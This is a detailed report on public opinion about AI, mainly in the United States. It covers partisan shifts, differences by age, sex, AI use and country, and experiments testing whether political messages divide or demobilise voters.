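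People are also less sure which party to trust on AI than on older issues. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center compared Harris and Trump in eight areas, the gap was smallest on AI regulation, at 65 points, compared with 75 or 76 points on immigration, inflation and the economy. About 22% of each party thought the two would have done about the same on AI, compared with 7% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans on immigration. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, and the Los Angeles Times reported that only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side was better equipped.

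Democrats and Republicans support regulation at similar rates when a question does not ask them to judge what the government has done. Navigator Research found that 63% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans wanted more regulation to limit AI's potential harm to society.

Recent shifts in opinion can also be bipartisan. Between Annenberg's spring and summer rounds, opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans. Because 93% of the spring respondents answered again in the summer, new respondents cannot explain much of that rise. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the centre, called the relative lack of polarization on AI "particularly striking" when the parties are divided on almost everything else.

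### Signs of sorting

The argument that opinion is sorting by party depends on how the gap between Democrats and Republicans has changed, not on how large it is. In the next table, a positive gap means that Democrats (or liberals, in YouGov's question) were more worried or critical.

| Question | Earlier gap | Latest gap | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence in government to regulate AI (Pew Research Center) | −16 (2024) | +13 (2026) | +29 |
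| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | −13 (2023) | +7 (2026) | +20 |
| Concern about AI ending humanity (YouGov) | −3 (2023) | +17 (2026) | +20 |
| AI will mean fewer jobs (Pew Research Center) | −12 (2024) | +7 (2026) | +19 |
| No confidence in AI companies (Pew Research Center) | −1 (2024) | +12 (2026) | +13 |
| Government has done too little (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | +24 (spring 2026) | +22 (summer 2026) | −2 |
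| Opposition to local data centres (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | +18 (spring 2026) | +15 (summer 2026) | −3 |

Five questions from two pollsters moved in the same direction, by 13 to 29 points, within two or three years. Party loyalty could explain the first row, but a change of president alone seems less likely to explain why liberals became more worried about human extinction. The wings of each party also moved first, as one would expect if people were learning which view of AI goes with their politics.

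Democrats' concern about AI has risen by 25 points since 2021 in Pew's polls. Opinion on climate change shows how such a shift can lead to a wide partisan gap. In Gallup's polls, worry about global warming averaged 49% among Democrats from 2009 to 2016 and has averaged 69% since 2017, while Republicans have become less worried. The climate gap is wide because the parties kept moving apart for years. Pew's and Gallup's questions are too different for an exact comparison.

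This reading has two problems. First, the first five rows begin before Trump's return to office, and the last two, which begin after it, show no widening. Much of the realignment may therefore have happened at once, around the change of government, instead of continuing month by month. Second, Pew's party gap on concern was twice as large in 2021 as it is now, and Republicans were then the more worried party. Democrats now worry more, but the gap would have to keep growing to exceed its 2021 size.

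A Democratic presidency would test whether party loyalty produced these shifts. If it did, Democrats should regain confidence in the government's handling of AI and Republicans should lose it again. If people have instead sorted by ideology, liberals should remain more worried than conservatives about jobs and human survival, whoever is president.

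## Differences by age, sex, AI use, expertise and country

The Annenberg Public Policy Center published its summer 2026 results by party, age and how often people had used AI in the past month, so readers can see which of the three divides the same 1,320 people most. The table covers all nine questions in that round about AI's effects, its regulation and data centres. Each figure is the gap between groups, in percentage points, in the share who gave the worried or critical answer. "Non-users" had not used AI in the past month, and "heavy users" had used it many times or almost every day.

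| Answer | Democrats minus Republicans | Under 30 minus 65 and over | Non-users minus heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US will be negative | 5 | 17 | 25 |
| Government has done too little | 22 | 4 | 8 |
| Oppose local data centres | 15 | 13 | 4 |
| Harm to employment | 16 | 19 | 1 |
| Harm to the environment | 21 | 32 | 8 |
| Harm to education | 13 | 22 | 18 |
| Harm to accuracy of news | 12 | 20 | 8 |
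| Harm to privacy | 9 | 8 | −1 |
| Harm to children's safety | 9 | 9 | 11 |

The average gap is 16 points by age, 14 by party and 9 by AI use. This comparison exaggerates the importance of age, because the age gap is measured only between the youngest and oldest adults, while Democrats and Republicans together make up most of the sample. Splitting the sample at age 50 would reduce the age gap on AI's effect on the country from 17 points to about 9. The margins of error are also wide, at roughly 7 points for the party gaps, 11 for age and 10 for AI use.

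Political party clearly matters most on only one question, whether the government has done enough about AI. It hardly matters to how people expect AI to affect the country, for which age and AI use matter more.

### Age

Older Americans used to be much more worried about AI than younger ones. Pew Research Center reports the share of each age group who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

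| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | Oldest minus youngest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% | 12 |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% | 16 |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% | 19 |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% | 20 |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% | 9 |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% | 4 |

Between 2024 and 2026, concern rose by 16 points among adults under 30 and fell by 9 among those aged 50 to 64. The remaining 4-point gap between the oldest and youngest adults is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 3,488. An article that says AI mainly worries older people may therefore be relying on a poll from 2023 or 2024.

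The share of adults under 30 who are mainly concerned rose 16 points in two years, and most of that increase must come from people who changed their minds. Over two years, about a sixth of the group turn 30 and leave it, and others turn 18 and join. This turnover could add 16 points only if nearly all the newcomers were mainly concerned and almost none of the leavers had been.

The pattern also depends on the question. In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues asked what effect AI would have on society over the next 20 years, and 48% of adults under 30 expected a negative effect, compared with 35% of those 65 and over. Part of that 13-point gap arises because more of the oldest group were unsure (21%, compared with 8% of the youngest). Among people who gave an opinion, about 52% of the youngest group and 44% of the oldest expected a negative effect.

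In the same survey, the share of people who said AI was advancing too quickly varied little by age, from 61% to 65%. By September, AP-NORC found more concern among people under 30 than among those 60 and over, according to the Los Angeles Times. Young people's worry may have kept growing over the summer, or the two panels may differ.

Poll results conflict most on whether young people are especially pessimistic about jobs. Newsmax's *Quinnipiac Poll* (2026) reports that in March, 81% of Generation Z (roughly, adults under 30) expected AI to reduce job opportunities, compared with 70% of all adults. In Pew's polls, the share of under-30s who expected fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, while among people 65 and over it was 63%. But CBS News (2026) reported in May that younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses, and suggested that younger people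 were more familiar with AI.

Familiarity is a weak explanation, because young adults in Pew's surveys also use AI more but are gloomier. How the samples were recruited may matter more. Quinnipiac, Pew and Annenberg recruited people at random, and all three found more pessimism about jobs among the young, while CBS used YouGov's opt-in panel. YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026), which used the same panel, also found young adults more hopeful, with 45% of those under 30 thinking AI was likely to bring economic gains for everyone, compared with less than a third of those 45 and over. Young people who join such panels may be unusually comfortable with technology.

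Fear of losing a job doesn't fully explain why young adults have become more negative about AI. In Annenberg's spring round, 29% of people under 30 were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 44% of those aged 30 to 49. The question didn't cover the fear of never being hired, which would mostly affect people starting their careers.

Young adults' objections to AI also extend beyond work. The largest age gap in Annenberg's summer results is on the environment, which 67% of the youngest group and 35% of the oldest expected AI to harm. Some of young adults' pessimism about AI may come from concern they already had about the environment. They are also less sure that AI tools are good for them. Gottfried and colleagues found that 25% of adults under 30 thought chatbots helped their creativity and 20% thought they hurt it, while older groups leaned more clearly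 towards "helped".

### Sex, race and income

Women are more sceptical of AI than men, mainly because fewer of them expect it to benefit society. In Pew's February survey, 11% of women and 22% of men expected AI to have a positive effect on society, while 43% of women and 36% of men expected a negative one. Women were also more likely to think AI was advancing too quickly (68%, compared with 58% of men).

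Men's greater use of AI has become a less convincing explanation for the difference in opinion between men and women. In 2024 men were 11 points more likely than women to use chatbots, but by 2026 the gap had narrowed to 50% and 47%. Men are still more likely to use them daily (27% compared with 20% of women). Pew has found similar differences between the sexes among teenagers and AI experts, so unfamiliarity with the technology is unlikely to be the whole reason.

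Asian Americans are the most hopeful racial group about AI. 41% expected it to affect them personally for the better and 20% for the worse, while white, Black and Hispanic adults were all more likely to expect it to affect them for the worse. The difference remained when Pew controlled for sex, age, income and education. The Asian sample included only English speakers and had a margin of error of 5.6 points, but the difference is large enough to hold despite these limits.

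Expectations of AI also differ by income. In upper-income households, 34% of people expected to benefit personally from AI and 24% expected to be worse off, compared with 17% and 32% in lower-income households. The difference between the parties was smaller. Among Republicans, 25% expected a positive effect on themselves and 29% a negative one, compared with 21% and 33% among Democrats.

More than half of men, of women, and of each racial group thought AI was advancing too quickly, so these groups are not sharply opposed.

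### People who use AI and people who don't

In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy AI users expected AI to have a positive effect on the country and 29% expected a negative one. Among non-users, 9% expected a positive effect and 54% a negative one. The size of that difference is uncertain because non-users were only 12 points more negative than heavy users in the spring, and people can move between the groups from one round to the next.

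Regular use might make people more comfortable with AI, but people who already like it are also more likely to take it up. Pew asked people who didn't use chatbots why not, and six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, followed by worries about privacy and accuracy. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 31% of employed people in a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults said their job required them to use AI, so some heavy users did not choose to use it. A single survey can't separate the effect of using AI from the reasons people use it.

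Greater knowledge doesn't seem to explain why users are more hopeful. Rutgers asked people to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and daily users got 49% right, compared with 48% for the whole sample. Random guessing would average about 50%. Yet 82% of the daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults.

Users and non-users differ much less over what to do about AI. In Annenberg's survey, 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little to regulate it and 6% thought it had done too much, compared with 71% and 13% of non-users. Rutgers found that 48% of daily users were worried about AI, almost the same as the 50% of all adults. Its sample was opt-in, but the result is consistent with Annenberg's, which came from randomly recruited respondents.

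Johns Hopkins University's *Even People Who Trust AI Want Rules for It* describes similar agreement on a specific rule. More than 70% of Americans wanted a right to deal with a human instead of an AI in medical, legal, educational and government settings, and both regular users and novices supported it. The survey covered 2,122 adults, according to Newswav's *Hate talking to AI customer support?*, and Christopher Honey, a neuroscientist on the research team, said the support among daily users had surprised the team. Their support is perhaps less surprising because a right to speak to a person takes nothing away from someone who likes using AI, whereas a slower release of new models would.

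The Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) refers to a divide between heavy AI users and the general public. The two groups differ more in what they expect from AI than in whether they think it needs more rules.

### Experts and the public

AI experts and the public have very different expectations of AI. In surveys that Pew conducted in 2024, 73% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of US adults. Heavy users and non-users of AI were also far apart on medical research in Annenberg's spring round, where 72% of heavy users and 31% of non-users expected a positive effect, but that 41-point gap was smaller than the 50-point gap in Pew's surveys.

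The question was about how people do their jobs, not how many jobs there will be, so an expert could expect both better tools and fewer workers. The experts had also chosen careers in the field, which gives them better information about it and a reason to think well of it. Experts and the public had similar views on regulation, and more than half of each group worried that the government would not go far enough.

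Experts are optimistic about AI's effect on work, but many still see some chance of catastrophe. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The median researcher put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, at about 5%. More than a third gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes that bad.

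These answers are hard to compare with polls of the public, which mostly ask whether a risk is "high" or "serious". One person may call a 5% chance of extinction low because extinction is still unlikely, while another may find it intolerably high. Experts and the public could therefore disagree less about extinction than they do about work, or use different words for the same odds. The researchers also answered before the incidents of 2026.

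### What education explains

Some differences between the parties exist because different kinds of people belong to them. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) showed this for the use of AI at work, using Gallup's panel of American workers. In early 2026, about 30% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans in the panel reported using AI at least a few times a week.

To find out why, they used regression, a statistical method that compares people who are alike in chosen respects. In their data for 2024 and 2025, which covered 17,369 workers aged 25 to 65, Democrats were 4.8 points more likely to be frequent users. But 57% of the Democrats had a college degree, compared with 30% of the Republicans, and graduates were 16.2 points more likely to use AI often than people who had never been to college. Those with some college education, who made up 23% of the Democrats and 30% of the Republicans,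 were 5.3 points more likely. Education should therefore produce a party gap of about

(0.57 − 0.30) × 16.2 + (0.23 − 0.30) × 5.3 ≈ 4.0 points.

When Bloom and Makridis adjusted for education, they found a partisan gap in frequent AI use of 0.8 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When they compared people of similar backgrounds in similar occupations and industries, Democrats were 2.1 points *less* likely to use AI often.

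Democrats are still more likely than Republicans to use AI at work, but the adjusted figure shows that party loyalty is probably not the reason. Brookings, a Washington think tank, applied similar reasoning to places. It found that AI most affects urban areas with many office workers, and warned against treating the politics of those areas as evidence of what people there think about AI.

Adjusting for a trait can also make little difference. Women made up 54% of the Democrats in the Gallup data and 40% of the Republicans, and in Pew's survey women were 10 points more likely than men to think AI was advancing too quickly. The higher share of women among Democrats would therefore create a party gap of only 0.14 × 10 = 1.4 points on that question, a small part of the 22-point gap that AP-NORC found.

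Fear of losing one's own job has followed a different course from AI use. Through 2025, about 14% of Democrats and 13% of Republicans thought technology or AI was likely to eliminate their job within five years, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By the first quarter of 2026 the gap had reached 4.2 points, and Bloom and Makridis report that education and occupation do not explain it. One quarter is weak evidence, but it fits the wider trend of Democrats growing more worried about AI and jobs.

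Rutgers found an even clearer reversal in confidence that AI would act in the public interest. Between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Neither party's education level could have changed enough in under two years to cause this. Even so, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted AI strictly regulated.

### Other countries

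Americans are among the most worried about AI in a 25-country survey that Pew published in 2025. IP CloseUp's *GOP and Dem Voters are Equally Concerned About A.I* summarises the results. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea. Across all 25 countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% felt both equally and 16% were more excited than concerned.

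Countries in this survey differ mainly in whether people are worried or ambivalent about AI. In South Korea, only 22% were more excited than concerned, and about six in ten were neither mainly excited nor mainly concerned. Israel had the highest share of people who were more excited than concerned, at 29%.

The other countries where people worry most about AI have no comparable AI industry, which counts against IP CloseUp's suggestion that Americans may worry more because the largest AI companies are based in the United States. Trust in government may matter more. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, combines several international surveys and finds that people in Southeast Asia are the most optimistic about AI and trust their own governments most to regulate it. Expectations are lower in North America and Europe. Among Americans in Pew's survey,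 44% trusted their country to regulate AI and 47% did not.

Britons seem less pessimistic than Americans about AI's effect on their own country. City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact* reports polling in which 31% expected a positive effect on the UK over the next three years and 28% a negative one. In Annenberg's summer survey, 18% of Americans expected a positive effect on the US over ten years and 39% a negative one. The different time frames may explain some of the gap, because people may expect the worst effects to take longer than three years.

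Whether AI will divide British voters is an open question. *AI as the next political divide* (Freedman, 2026) is a guest post on the subject by the polling firm Focaldata. Focaldata's earlier *The "collar flip".... what if class politics shifted in the UK?* (2025) estimated how exposed different parts of the country were to AI and considered how this might change class politics. It modelled where the affected jobs are, so it can suggest where a political divide might form but cannot show whether one has formed.

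The main evidence so far points to broad agreement in Britain, with one important exception. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) drew on a survey of 2,911 British adults and five focus groups, and tested six policy trade-offs. According to the publisher's summary (Diffusion, *UK Compass*), the public was closely divided only on whether the National Health Service should share patients' data with technology companies to improve its services, with the two sides 7 points apart. Remaining supporters of the governing Labour Party tended to favour sharing, while voters it had lost tended to oppose it more strongly. The report argues for regulation, so its claims of consensus deserve the same caution as those of American campaigners.

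Evidence from the rest of Europe is older. *Understanding support for AI regulation* analysed June 2023 telephone interviews with 1,506 randomly selected people in Germany. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate, and also on whether they meant to vote for the left or the right. In the seven-country experiment, by contrast, economic ideology had no effect on the kind of AI rules people chose. Both findings can hold if politics affects how much regulation people want but not what they want it to achieve.

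The reversal between the parties is the finding most likely to be specific to the United States, because much of it coincided with a change of president. The pessimism of young adults may also be specific to the United States. Earlier research from several countries, reviewed in the German study, generally found younger people more optimistic about AI than older people. But young Americans were also less worried than older Americans until 2025, so that research may only show what young people elsewhere thought before opinion shifted.

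## Whether political messages divide opinion on AI

In Pew's polls, Republicans worried about AI more than Democrats did in 2023, but by 2026 Democrats worried more. Political scientists have two main explanations for how an issue comes to divide the parties, which differ on who changes position first.

One explanation for division over AI is that political leaders cause it. Few people have time to study a new subject, so many rely on an elite cue, a signal from a politician or other prominent figure that shows followers which side their group is on. A Republican with no opinion on whether states should regulate AI may come to oppose it after hearing that President Trump does, and a Democrat may come to support it for the same reason. In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) found that when party leaders are far apart, party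 endorsements influence opinion more and the substance of arguments influences it less.

In three survey experiments in Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, people followed their party much less if they read that lobbyists and campaign donors were behind its position. Party messages that favour AI companies may have little influence for this reason. According to Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026), Trump's order against state AI laws gave the industry one of its key priorities, after Congress had almost unanimously defeated an earlier attempt to stop states from regulating AI.

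The rival explanation is that parties later adopt beliefs that voters already hold. The political scientist Kyle Saunders, who has argued for a version of this view since the 1990s, analysed American election surveys from 1952 to 2004 with Alan Abramowitz. They found that people's party was more closely tied to their ideology than to their membership of social groups. In *AIPolitics 19*, Saunders expects AI to become part of the divisions that already exist among voters.

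The explanations differ on when a party gap should appear. If voters follow leaders, it should appear only after leaders take clear and opposite positions. If leaders follow voters, it should appear before then.

### The cues voters have received

American leaders have sent mixed messages about AI. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (August 2026) reported that Kathy Hochul, New York's Democratic governor, had briefly sounded like Trump before she ordered a moratorium. A White House official then accused Democrats of wanting to stifle innovation. But activists with ties to the Tea Party, a conservative movement, were protesting against data centres and telling Republicans to stop ignoring them.

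Saunders thinks AI divides donors, political staff and policy specialists in a new way, because it puts part of the labour left and part of the populist right on the same side. Most voters haven't followed them into pro-AI and anti-AI camps. He also suggests that Democrats may dislike AI because its best-known owners include Elon Musk and Peter Thiel. If so, they are rejecting AI because prominent people on the other side promote it.

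In other countries, party positions are clearer but politicians seldom mention them. In *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) used a language model to classify 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Speeches about AI and work made up less than 1% of the total even in 2026. Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2% were to support adoption and investment, 21.8% to regulate or restrict AI, 20.6% to train workers and 2.3% to compensate them.

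Conservative and liberal parties mostly presented AI as an opportunity, while the radical left most often wanted to restrict it. Radical-right parties sided with the mainstream right, although earlier research had found that workers at risk from automation were more likely to vote for the radical right. Parties in government were more favourable to AI than parties in opposition, even after Chueri and Törnberg adjusted for party family. Some apparently ideological differences in leaders' speeches may therefore depend on who is in office. Chueri and Törnberg studied what politicians said about work, so their results can't show whether voters heard those messages or whether warnings about extinction follow the same pattern.

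Two polls by campaigning groups give a rough idea of how Americans respond to Trump's position. Demand Progress (2025), a progressive group, asked about a bill in Congress that would stop states from regulating AI, a policy known as preemption. When the question named no sponsor, 30% of Democrats supported the bill and 57% opposed it. The group then told Democrats that Trump and some Republicans were behind the bill and asked what Democratic leaders should do. In response, 14% said leaders should support it and 71% said they should oppose it.

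Cue theory predicts this change, but the change is weak evidence for the theory. The same people answered both questions, one after the other, and a person can tolerate a bill while wanting party leaders to fight it. Opposition was also well ahead of support before the survey mentioned Trump. Among Republicans, 41% supported the bill and 47% opposed it, so most of his own party had not adopted his preference.

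The other poll, the Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, found that Trump voters in Republican states were less likely to support candidates who favoured preemption. The institute campaigns on protecting children from AI, so it had an interest in that result.

Trump may have had more influence on how Republicans feel about AI in general. In the Harris survey that Axios published in May 2026, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. Axios suggested that Trump's embrace of AI might be reassuring people in his party. But the survey did not test that explanation against others, and people do not always remember their past opinions accurately.

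### Beliefs about who wins and who loses

The main evidence that voters formed beliefs first comes from a YouGov survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians in November 2023, which Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues analysed in *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*. They asked respondents whether AI would replace workers or help them, and how it would affect hiring, wages, prices and product quality.

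They then used latent class analysis, a method that finds groups of people with similar patterns of answers. Suppose 1,000 people say whether AI will replace workers and whether it will lower wages, and 500 say yes to each question. If the two answers were unrelated, about 250 people would say yes to both. If 410 do, the population may contain two hidden groups of 500, one whose members have a 90% chance of saying yes to each question and one whose members have a 10% chance:

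500 × 0.9² + 500 × 0.1² = 405 + 5 = 410.

A person who says yes twice then has a 99% chance (405/410) of belonging to the first group. A person who says yes once is equally likely to belong to either group. With more questions, software searches for the number of groups, their sizes and their typical answers that best reproduce the whole pattern of responses.

*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) identifies four groups: Complementers, who think AI will help workers; Substituters, who think it will replace them; Skeptics, who doubt its promised effects; and Uncertains, who have not made up their minds. Complementers tended to favour policies that help people adapt, such as retraining. Substituters were more likely to favour heavy AI regulation, taxes on automation and restrictions on immigration. The groups also voted differently, and the researchers concluded that politicians could easily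 exploit these divisions.

The study supports a weaker claim than *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026), which described the public's beliefs as "deeply divided". Latent class analysis sorts people into groups even if their views vary gradually, as it could sort adults into "short" and "tall". At least one of the study's four groups consists of people without a settled view, so the results don't show a public split into two hostile halves.

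The survey shows that beliefs about AI were related to party before most leaders had taken a clear position, which supports the view that voters move first. But the parties later swapped positions. *Could AI Become a Substitute for Immigration?* (Magistro, Borwein and colleagues, 2024) described Democrats as the more optimistic party and Republicans as the sceptics, yet by 2026 Democrats were more likely to expect job losses. If people had chosen their party partly for its fit with their beliefs about AI, the parties should not have traded places within three years. Those beliefs were probably too weakly tied to party to keep the pattern stable. The Substituters' favoured policies also suggest a weak tie, since restricting immigration is mainly a Republican cause and taxing automation is closer to the Democratic left.

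*Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* gives another reason to doubt that voters simply copy politicians. It compared 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians most often thought AI would help workers and favoured long-term policies, while constituents were more likely to think it would replace workers and wanted protection from immediate harm. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the make-up of the two groups. But local politicians' messages don't reach most voters, so national leaders might still have more influence.

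### What made state lawmakers split

Old disputes can divide lawmakers over AI even without cues from leaders, just as they divide the public over AI's environmental effects. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026), a study of American state legislators, identifies four triggers for such division: how lawmakers define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who lobbies for or against it, and which established area of policy it falls into.

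A survey emailed to 7,355 legislators in December 2021 received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. Concern about AI hardly differed by party. Among Democrats, 76% thought its social and ethical risks were a major concern, as did 70% of Republicans, and 65% of all respondents wanted to start regulating immediately. The parties disagreed more about the method, with 67% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans preferring formal government regulation to something looser. The survey of local officials showed a similar difference over regulation.

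The partisan gap also varied by policy area. Among Democratic legislators, 51% thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. For self-driving vehicles, the shares were 28% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans.

A response rate of about 2% makes these figures uncertain. The sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so the 33-point gap on policing has a margin of error of about 17 points. That gap is probably real, but the two parties could also differ by 20 points on ethical risks, where they appear to agree.

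Jacobson and colleagues also followed AI legislation in three states through hearings and votes.

| Legislation | What it did | How lawmakers voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened software that assesses defendants before trial to public inspection | Unanimously in favour |
| Illinois, 2019 | Required employers to notify applicants, and get their consent, before AI reviewed video interviews | With support from both parties |
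| Illinois, 2021 | Required some employers that use AI in hiring to report applicants' race and ethnicity | With some Republicans against |
| Colorado, 2021 | Required insurers to test their use of AI and report the results | Along party lines |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools | With Republicans divided |

Idaho's bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Some lawmakers denied that there was any racial bias to correct, so its Republican sponsor dropped that requirement and argued for transparency instead. In Illinois, requiring employers to notify applicants caused no dispute, but requiring them to report on race did, even without penalties.

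Witnesses may have influenced the votes on two Colorado bills. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups spoke for the insurance bill, ten insurance associations opposed it or asked for major changes, and no academics took part. A year later, six academics supported the facial recognition bill, which was stricter but won more Republican votes. Industry sometimes supported regulation, as in Idaho, where the trade body for companies that sell bail insurance helped draft the law because risk-assessment software threatened their business.

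These cases show how existing arguments about race or the size of government can spread to AI, but they can't show which trigger matters most, because the two Colorado bills differed in subject, witnesses and policy tool. Jacobson and colleagues also studied only bills that became law, so they could have missed proposals that failed because of partisanship. They warn that early agreement on mild rules may have been a "pseudo-consensus", with Democrats accepting a first step towards stricter regulation and Republicans accepting a way to avoid it.

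### Messages from an invented politician

Experiments can test directly whether political messages divide people. In the largest one on AI, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy between October 10 and November 4, 2024. They preregistered the study, recording their plans before collecting the data.

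In one experiment, participants read one of three statements by an invented politician, or none, as randomly assigned. The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. The pessimistic one predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced one called the future uncertain and promised to promote AI and automation while protecting workers. Participants who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing.

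Battiston and colleagues then asked whether politicians should intervene, and whether respondents would sign an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition on Change.org. The table gives the answers of people who read no statement and the change, in percentage points, that each statement produced.

| Answer | No statement | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | 64% | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
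| Willing to sign a petition | 45% | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant change |

The statements changed what people wanted in the expected directions, but none of them made people more willing to act. The optimistic statement mainly reduced support for the pessimistic petition, and the balanced statement mainly reduced support for the optimistic one. Among people willing to sign a petition, these two statements increased the share who chose the balanced one by 3.9 and 6.1 points, respectively. Battiston and colleagues concluded that politicizing AI reduces both mobilization and polarization, which could explain why parties had mostly avoided the subject.

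That conclusion is broader than the results support. The pessimistic statement, which most resembles a campaign warning, did not significantly reduce willingness to sign or move people towards the balanced petition. More accurately, hopeful or even-handed messages made people slightly less willing to act. Willingness to sign fell by 3 percentage points from 45%, or about one willing signer in 15.

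Nearly 43% of all respondents said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. Battiston and colleagues could not link signatures to the statements people had read, so they could not test whether any statement affected whether people signed.

The statements reduced polarization because they mostly affected people who disagreed with them. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs, while the pessimistic one raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. In a real campaign, people choose much of what they read and may seldom hear the other side. That would keep optimists and pessimists from converging in this way, but it would not necessarily polarize them further, since messages that people already agreed with had little effect on them.

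The effects also seem to have been brief. When 2,991 of the respondents answered again about two months later, Battiston and colleagues found no differences between the groups' views on policy. With roughly 750 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference is about 5 points, so the smaller effects could have lasted without being detected. The experiment also presented each message only once, whereas a campaign would repeat it.

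### Warnings of extinction and concern about present harms

Some critics of AI companies argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and false information. If so, campaigners on the two kinds of risk would be competing for the public's attention.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI catastrophe, AI's present harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across topics.

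In the first and third experiments, headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. Ratings of its ability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second increase was not significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses. Even if all of them were false, a 5% threshold would produce three or four "significant" results by chance. In the second experiment, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, suggesting distraction, but the difference was just short of significance after the adjustment (p = 0.051). The third experiment, which had more participants, found a small difference in the opposite direction that could easily be due to chance.

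People who hear that AI might end humanity don't seem to stop worrying about its present harms, but they could give both dangers the top score in the survey. Critics are also concerned about how governments and journalists use limited time and money, which a survey of readers can't measure.

### Whether politicizing AI splits the public or puts it off

The Borwein study and the Battiston experiment addressed different questions, though their conclusions seem opposed. The first concludes that politicians could easily divide the public over AI, and the second that messages about AI bring people together. Borwein, Magistro and colleagues found that beliefs were related to party at one point in time, but did not test whether a politician could strengthen that relationship. Battiston and colleagues did test messages, but from an unknown politician, to whom respondents had no loyalty. The effects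 did not differ by political ideology, which suggests that arguments alone don't divide left from right. The experiment did not test whether the same arguments would do so if they came from Trump.

Researchers could test whether political messages divide opinion on AI by describing the same proposal to several random groups and changing only which politician is said to support or oppose it. Suppose 70% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans support licences for AI companies when the question names no politician. When it adds that Trump opposes the licences, support is 80% among Democrats and 45% among Republicans. Mentioning his opposition would have widened the gap between the parties from 10 percentage points to 35. Neither Battiston and colleagues nor Hoes and Gilardi ran such a test.

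On current evidence, arguments about AI can change which policies people prefer without dividing them by party. Party names probably do divide people, but the evidence for this comes mainly from polls that name Trump, such as Annenberg's comparison of him with Kamala Harris, and those polls partly measure what people think of him. The claim that politicizing AI puts people off has the weakest support, because it rests on small changes in what people said they would do.

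The experiments are also old for such a fast-moving subject. Battiston and colleagues finished their main survey just before the 2024 election, when 30% of people gave no clear opinion on how AI would affect jobs. The fall in willingness to sign came from people without clear prior views. There are probably fewer of them now, so a similar message might discourage fewer people.

Politicians have also stopped avoiding the subject, and AI groups spent heavily on the 2026 campaign. ITIF pointed out that Blue Rose's poll partly tested which AI messages would increase support for Democrats. Hoes and Gilardi's findings have held up better, since people in 2026 polls still ranked job losses and misinformation well above extinction as concerns.

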